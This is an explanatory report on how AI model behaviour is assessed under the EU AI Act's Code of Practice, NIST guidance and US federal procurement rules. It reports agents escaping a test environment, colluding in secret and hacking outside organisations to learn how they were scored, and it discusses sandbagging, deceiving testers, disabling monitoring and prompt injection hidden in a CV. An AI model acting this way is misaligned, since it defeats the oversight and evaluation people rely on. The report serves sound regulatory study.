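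The Code doesn't define "human values" beyond its one example, fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives assessors a published text to work from, whereas with "human values" alone they would have to argue about whose values count. Alignment with human intent is a separate matter and can conflict with these rights, which a single "alignment" score would hide. For example, if a recruiter tells the model to reject everyone over 50, a model that obeys follows human intent but disregards a fundamental right.

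The Code defines lawlessness more fully, as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. A model has no legal duties of its own, so the tester has to ask what the law would require of a human assistant doing the same job. The test therefore uses a standard that the developer didn't write. It also needs lawyers, because the duties differ between countries and "reasonable regard" is a matter of judgement.

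Signatories to the Code must assess the risk of loss of control. The Code traces that risk to the propensities of misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, and to abilities such as self-replication. Signatories therefore can't dismiss these propensities as too speculative to examine. The Code doesn't name discriminatory bias or lawlessness as sources of loss of control, but developers may include them. Existing benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, cover the ten propensities very unevenly.

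### Gathering and weighing the evidence

The developer next analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and evaluates the model. It also works out how the harm could unfold and estimates how likely and severe it would be. Evaluations can range from sets of questions to simulations, and some testing must be open-ended so that it can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

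Appendix 3.1 requires three kinds of rigour. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, which calls for large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and test questions that were not in the training data. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

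Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do or tends to do so that tests don't understate it. The developer must limit the risk that weak testing hides a capability or tendency, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). At a minimum, the testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and must give the model tools and software like those it will have in use.

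The Code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and propensities. This definition suits capabilities better than propensities, which testers need to observe under ordinary conditions. The requirement to match the expected use therefore matters more for propensities. To find out whether a model discriminates when it screens CVs, a tester should give it a recruiter's normal instructions and workload, with no hint that anyone is interested in discrimination. The test still fails if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual.

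Evaluation teams must have suitable expertise and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must generally test the model as well.

The developer can express its final estimate as a number or in words such as "unlikely" and "high impact". For loss of control, words are probably more honest. Testers can measure how often a model disobeys an instruction in a simulation, but there is little data on how often this leads to a catastrophe.

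### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Like the maker of a high-risk system, the developer sets its own pass mark, but Measure 4.1 constrains its form. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "may additionally incorporate" propensities.

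In tests, a model with modest capabilities might lie about its mistakes and try to switch off monitoring whenever it can, but lose track of any task after ten minutes. If the tiers depend only on capabilities, this model belongs in the lowest tier for loss of control, and its developer may conclude that the risk is acceptable with few safeguards. A much more capable model that behaved very well in the same tests would belong in a higher tier and need more safeguards.

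One good reason for this design is that a model that can't carry out a plan is unlikely to escape human control, however badly it behaves. Capabilities are also easier to measure than propensities, which further training can change quickly. But some harms take little ability. A model can mislead a user about a rejected job application without long-term planning, and with enough users, a mild tendency to do so affects many people. A modest model can also become more capable after release if someone gives it better tools or more computing power, and its harmful propensities will then matter more.

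The Code partly makes up for this. The developer must consider all the evidence it has gathered, including evidence about propensities, and justify why its tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It must also build in a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around. The Code gives no figure for the margin. A regulator who wanted to challenge the release of the dishonest but modest model could reasonably start with the missing or inadequate margin.

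For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Oddly, this means a developer that keeps discrimination on its list could set a limit based only on how often the model discriminates, but not one based only on how often it resists being shut down.

Another provision gives more weight to capabilities than to propensities. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference in capabilities or propensities that would materially increase the risk. A model that is more deceptive than the reference model, but no more capable, could therefore qualify if the developer doesn't know it is more deceptive.

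If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

### The Model Report

The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. Measure 7.1 requires the report to include the model specification. The specification must state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The AI Office can then compare what the developer intended with what the tests found, but the Code doesn't require the intended principles to be good.

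Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for going ahead. The developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, explain its safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Under Measure 7.3, the report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the methods and scoring used. It compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when fully elicited. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

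Five samples are enough to show whether a test is realistic and whether the scoring makes sense, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1.5% of runs, the probability that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − 0.985^5, or about 7%. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to include any run that materially affects how people understand the risk, but the developer decides which runs those are.

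A company needs to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a model's propensities change materially or a serious incident undermines the report's reasoning. The company publishes only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### An example entry for lawlessness

The Code has no set form for each propensity. An entry on lawlessness might look like the one below, which uses invented figures for an invented model that its developer plans to sell as an office agent.

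| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and source | Loss of control, with lawlessness as a possible source |
| Scenario | While preparing notes on job applicants, the agent finds a colleague's password and opens confidential medical files to finish sooner |
| Intended behaviour | The specification limits the model to the access its operator has granted, and ranks this above finishing the task |
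| Evaluation | 60 simulated office tasks, ten runs of each; lawyers judge every run without knowing which version of the model produced it |
| Elicitation | The same tools, instructions and time limits as the planned product, with no mention of the law |
| First result | Unlawful access in 9 of 600 runs, or 1.5%; 95% confidence interval about 0.8% to 2.8% |
| Tier and limit | Second of three capability tiers, since the model completes day-long tasks unaided; for this tier the developer adds a limit of 2% on unlawful access, which its safety margin lowers to 1% |
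| Decision | Not acceptable, because the interval extends above 1%; the developer retrains the model and blocks its access to stored passwords |
| Second result | No unlawful access in 600 runs on new tasks; the interval extends to about 0.6%, so the developer accepts the risk in this scenario |
| What would reopen the question | New tools, a similar incident in use, or signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

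A reviewer should question three parts of this entry. The intervals treat all 600 runs as independent, but ten runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty is larger. The second test also combines retraining with a password block. If the block alone prevented the breaches, the model may be as likely as before to break the law wherever a customer leaves the block out. The developer should also report results for the retrained model without the block. If customers' agents come across such a password 100,000 times a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 breaches, and the developer would have to explain why that is acceptable without a figure from the Code to rely on.

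### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Articles 91 to 93 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (AGORA, 2024) contain the Commission's main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

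The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did. This matters for tests of propensities, because a developer that saw the questions could train the model to answer them well. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach. Once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to respond.

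Breaches of the duties and obstruction can each be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini, quoted by the technology news site The Next Web, warns that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The power to fine puts the Commission in a stronger position than it had in the first half of 2026, when it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

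The enforcement unit is small, with 36 people on the eve of 2 August, according to The Next Web. It can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission lists Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, among the members. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, so the maker of the hiring tool could report a model developer that it believes has broken the rules. Another channel lets people who work with model developers report violations securely.

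The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes them as covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. In October, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

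Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months will shape whether developers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. Two incidents from the summer have made those choices harder.

### The agent incidents and the dispute over internal testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies that day. Both companies have signed the Code.

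In the OpenAI case, the agents' behaviour resembled several of the ten propensities. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Collusion is an obvious label for this behaviour, and so is lawlessness, since a person who broke into another company's systems for that reason would probably have committed a crime. The attack also took considerable hacking ability, so it would have been a concern under tiers based on capabilities alone.

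Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. However, the incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. Article 2, shown with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes from the Act's scope research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world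 conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting, which is a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory by accident.

There are also arguments for the Commission's position. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to reporting a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. According to the Commission's general FAQ, internal use also counts as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

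The answer may depend on which models the companies were testing. If no one outside the company had yet used the model, the wording of the exclusion favours the company. If it was a version of a model already on sale, the Commission can argue that the duty to assess that model's risks already applied, and that the test exposed a failure to meet it. That argument seems safer, since it doesn't require a court to read the exclusion narrowly. If the companies won the argument about unreleased models, the AI Office would have little power over a model until its release, even if the developer already had evidence of dangerous behaviour.

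The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could do so that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources believe that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they took place during internal research. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

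## Using the US NIST framework to assess behaviour

US federal law mostly leaves private companies to decide how to assess their AI systems. The main federal guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector. The company that sells the CV-screening tool and the developer of the tool's language model could both use the framework, and an employer could use it to decide what to ask them.

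### Four functions and seven characteristics

At the core of the framework are 72 short statements of what good risk management achieves, grouped under four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, who answers for what, staff training and dealings with suppliers.
- Map covers the background to a particular system: its purpose, the people it affects, what could go wrong and how much risk the organisation will accept.
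- Measure covers testing and monitoring.
- Manage covers decisions about the results, such as whether to release the system, what to fix first and when to switch it off.

The Govern function applies throughout, while a company repeats the other three functions for each system. When mapping the hiring tool, for example, the company might find that recruiters read only the first ten applicants listed. It would then need to measure whether an applicant's name affects who reaches the top ten, because that effect could be large even if the effect on the average score is small.

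The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant to do, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions.
- Safe: it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system, and somebody answers for what it does.
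- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it produced an output and what the output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's personal information and their control over it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

None of the seven characteristics concerns a model's values as such. In NIST's summary, responsible practices help to align decisions about a system's design and use "with intended aim and values". The decisions are the organisation's, and presumably the values are too, so a company could follow the framework without asking what its model tends to prioritise. An assessor who wants to know can fit the question under one of the characteristics. For instance, a tendency to mark down older applicants belongs under fairness, and a tendency to invent qualifications under validity.

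The characteristics can conflict. For example, checking for ethnic bias can reduce applicants' privacy. Under the framework, an organisation can analyse how large such a trade-off is, but how to resolve it depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". The organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it.

The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. It recommends using human judgement to choose metrics and their thresholds, and offers no default figures.

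### The Measure outcomes that concern behaviour

Six of the 22 outcomes under Measure are especially useful for assessing behaviour. The evidence in the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Possible evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records what it will not or cannot measure | A ranked list of risks, with a note that nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed |
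| Measure 1.3 | Involves internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both | A review by an outside specialist in recruitment tests |
| Measure 2.3 | Demonstrates performance under conditions similar to deployment | Results from real job adverts, with CVs in the usual mixture of formats |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitors the system's behaviour in use | Monthly scores, with an alert if they shift |
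| Measure 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Selection rates by group, and scores for CVs that differ only in the name |
| Measure 2.13 | Checks how well its own metrics and tests work | A comparison of the problems found in testing with those that employers later reported |

The requirement in Measure 1.1 to record what the company can't measure is especially helpful for assessing values, because many tendencies have no accepted metric. For example, the company may have no good test of whether its tool favours applicants who flatter the employer. If the report doesn't mention this gap, a reader may assume that someone tested for this bias and found none. Measure 3.2 suggests considering other ways to track such risks, which could mean having recruiters note odd rankings.

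Measure 2.3 is straightforward to apply to the hiring tool but harder to apply to the underlying language model, which has thousands of uses. The model's developer has to choose a few typical uses and explain why they are typical. Good results in office work don't show how the model behaves in conversation with a lonely teenager.

The framework doesn't define fairness for Measure 2.11, and it says that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses. It distinguishes systemic bias, statistical bias and human cognitive bias. In hiring, these could be a long history of favouring men for promotion in an industry, a test sample with too few older applicants, and a recruiter who treats a score as final. Testing the model alone would probably miss the recruiter's effect on the outcome. The framework also warns that reducing bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair. For example, a hiring tool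 might select similar shares of every group but have an application form that blind applicants can't use.

The words "and/or" weaken Measure 1.3 by letting a company rely entirely on its own experts, as long as they weren't the system's front-line developers. Those experts could come from a neighbouring team with the same manager and the same interest in a launch as the developers.

### From a described risk to evidence

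NIST published a supplement for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. The Generative AI Profile, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* explains, helps organisations identify the particular risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, and proposes actions to manage them. It names twelve risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
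- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data, models and software from suppliers

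The Profile links each suggested action to one of the framework's outcomes and to the risks that the action addresses.

The Profile calls hallucination "confabulation" and attributes it to models learning to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Under Measure 2.5, it suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use, and avoiding conclusions drawn from narrow or anecdotal tests. A system's high score on a general knowledge quiz would therefore be poor evidence of how it handles CVs.

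Suppose the hiring tool gives a short reason for each score and cites the CV as its source. The company takes 400 of these explanations, each with five factual claims, and has two people compare all 2,000 claims with the CVs. They find 36 claims that the CVs don't support, in 30 of the explanations. The errors therefore make up 1.8% of claims but affect 7.5% of applicants. The second figure is more relevant, since one invented gap in employment can lose somebody an interview. At 50,000 applications a year, it would mean about 3,750 people with at least one false statement in their file.

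To help show what kind of problem this is, the company could also give the model each false claim with the CV and ask whether the claim is correct. If the model usually recognises the error, it had at least some of the ability it needed, and the fault may be a tendency to give convincing explanations rather than accurate ones. If it doesn't, the problem is probably one of capability, such as misreading tables.

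Under the Manage function, the company might make the tool quote the relevant line of the CV for every claim, then repeat the test on new applications. The file should contain the sample, the instructions to the checkers, both error rates and the reason for accepting any remaining error rate. The Profile doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

### The revision under way

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Reports on unofficial websites conflict about whether a draft of the revision exists. In June 2026, NIST announced on the framework's main page only that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, it still described a revised version as "in progress" in its resource centre, without linking to a draft or giving a date. The OECD policy database's entry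 *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), last updated in May, also mentions no new version.

Assessors should therefore cite version 1.0 for now. They should also save a dated copy, because NIST warns that the online pages may change.

The deletions could affect assessments of behaviour. One group of outcomes under Govern explicitly prioritises diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. The Action Plan's instruction doesn't mention bias testing, so Measure 2.11 may remain, although the framework's explanation of fairness also refers to equity. The Profile's entry on information integrity covers misinformation, but the instruction names the framework, not the Profile. US discrimination law will still apply to hiring whatever NIST deletes.

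### Guidance on evaluation in 2026

NIST has published other guidance, much of it through CAISI, its centre for AI standards and testing. The newest documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI". Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported the presidential order behind the change on 30 September. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The framework keeps its original name on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

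Most of this year's work concerns capabilities. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a Scale AI test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST also launched a programme in July that grades models on exclusive data. This should make it harder for a model to do well by having seen the questions in training. Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026) lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety.

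The US also belongs to an international network of government institutes that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July. Members discussed unsolved problems in evaluating AI agents at the network's meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The document most relevant to a model's tendencies is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, preserving evidence and notifying the government.

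The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act.

A tester could use this definition to score an agent's behaviour. If a recruitment agent opens confidential medical files to finish its work sooner, that is probably a control incident, even if nobody wrote a rule against it. If the agent opens the files because an applicant hid instructions to do so in a CV, the company has a security problem, but the incident is weaker evidence of what the agent tends to do without an attacker directing it. The definition does not specify how many control incidents a company may accept in testing.

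### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

Voluntary guidance can become binding on a company if a law refers to it, a contract includes it or a court treats it as a sign of reasonable care. On the last point, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use a draft NIST cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for a company's diligence. For companies that sell to the federal government, guidance can become binding by contract partly through M-26-04.

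Texas's 2025 AI act gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. NIST could therefore change what the defence requires by revising the Profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

California's SB 53 works less directly, because it doesn't name NIST or require a developer to adopt any particular standard. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy organisation. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe in it how they incorporate national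 standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

However, a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it promises to have outsiders test every new model in the way NIST recommends and then skips a test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to make few or vague promises. The law partly limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the developer sets the thresholds.

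SB 53 can also give guidance legal force more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the document's standards. The October practices on incidents may not be strict enough to qualify, since California normally requires a report within 15 days.

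SB 53 covers only a small part of a model's behaviour. A biased hiring tool, for example, is well outside its definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include a model evading its developer's control, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

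Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They don't have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exception keeps routine test results out of the reporting system, but the state may then miss the clearest early evidence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

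### State laws after the federal challenge

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI. The Markup expected it to hit California hardest (*State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Colorado's AI Act would have covered hiring tools and given some companies a defence for following NIST's framework. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court fully blocked it three days after that, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In June, Jung expected the governor to sign a bill replacing the law with a narrower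 one.

The state laws on the most advanced models have fared better. *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026), from the think tank AEI, lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus, despite federal opposition, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Congress could still override these laws. A draft bill from a Democrat and a Republican in the House would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that this might take time. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal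 body.

### Documentation without a standard

Critics can point out that the framework sets no thresholds, so a company can document all its choices and still not have met any standard. Suppose two vendors sell hiring tools that make a false statement about 7.5% of applicants. One has decided to tolerate 10% and the other 1%. The first can release its tool and truthfully advertise that it followed NIST's framework, while the second has to fix the same fault. Unlike the EU's Article 9, the framework also doesn't stop the first vendor from picking 10% after seeing the result.

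NIST replies that the framework has to suit organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting slogans, where an editor reads every line, would be alarming in one that summarises medical records. AEI makes a related case for the state laws, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But that argument doesn't extend to NIST's framework, which doesn't require companies to disclose anything.

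NIST has good reason not to set one error rate for every use, because flexibility is needed, but a vendor should still set a limit for its own product and disclose it. An employer choosing between the two tools should ask each vendor what limit it set, when it set it and what the test results were. The employer can then put its own limit in the contract and require a new test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

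## Showing that a model is truthful and politically neutral for US federal buyers

US federal agencies must include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts for language models, whereas private employers can choose whether to limit a model's behaviour by contract. The federal requirement comes from an executive order and the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04. Neither document sets a test or a pass mark, so agencies and vendors have had to work out what counts as evidence.

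### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty where the reliable information is incomplete or conflicting.
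- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favour an ideology. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. Vought's memo of 11 December 2025 repeats the principles but omits the example.

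The ban on encoded judgements covers only those encoded "intentionally". If a model leans to one side only because most of its training text did, the developer has arguably encoded nothing on purpose. If the developer secretly instructs the model to treat one party leniently, that looks like a breach even if the effect is too small for a test to detect. So besides testing the model's answers, an agency needs evidence of what the developer intended, such as the model specification, the system prompt and the instructions for scoring answers in training. The general requirement that the model be neutral doesn't mention intent, so an agency could try to rely on it to object to an accidental lean.

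The memo covers any language model that an agency procures, including one inside another product. If a federal agency bought the CV-screening tool, the software company would have to obtain documents from the language model's developer. Truthfulness would probably matter more than neutrality there, as Vought says it does for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo doesn't apply to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, or to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems. Agencies don't have to apply it to models under a free, open-source licence, but they should check such models against the principles before using them.

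An agency must ask the vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A vendor could supply all four without testing its model for political bias.

For a riskier use, such as a chatbot that answers the public, the agency can request more. The enhanced list includes system prompts, content filters, training methods that affect accuracy, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to another company's model. It also includes changes made to comply with foreign regulation, so a developer that retrained its model to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice might have to disclose the retraining to a US agency. The memo mentions pairs of political prompts as one way to test for bias, but it doesn't specify how many pairs to use or what score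 is good enough.

The memo tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This helps an agency terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. It also increases the vendor's legal risk if it makes a false statement, because a company that knowingly misleads the government about a material requirement can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label is not decisive and that courts must also consider whether the requirement really affected the government's decision to pay. A vendor that promises a "neutral" model without defining the word still takes a risk it could easily avoid.

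Agencies had to issue new purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and include a way for staff to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it, and the order has no expiry date.

### How agencies have written the principles into contracts

The Energy Department's acquisition letter of 8 May 2026 goes further than the memo. Its standard clause requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. A systematic lean would breach the clause even if the contractor didn't intend it.

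The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, using pairs of prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and re-verify compliance every year. If the department finds a material failure, the contractor gets time to correct it. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't define how large a bias must be to count as systematic, although the letter requires contracting officers to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. For now, the letter excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories, because applying the policy to research proved too complicated.

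The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, needed three versions to settle its clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), named DEI as a dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. The government could test the model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft offered no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological.

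The June draft dropped the reference to DEI, but it also dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have had to ensure compliance rather than only make efforts to comply. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that this was the one area where the new draft was stricter. The government would have had to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited bias as the reason for an adverse action. The draft drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that, according to a coalition of contractors, companies that only operate or integrate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

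GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the contractor has seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says that the clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

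| Text | Promise on neutrality | Testing | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Contract terms must address both principles | The agency may request the vendor's bias tests | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | The contractor tests, and re-verifies every year | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
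| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to be neutral; no intentional partisan judgements | The government may use secret benchmarks | Suspension; vendor pays reasonable decommissioning costs |
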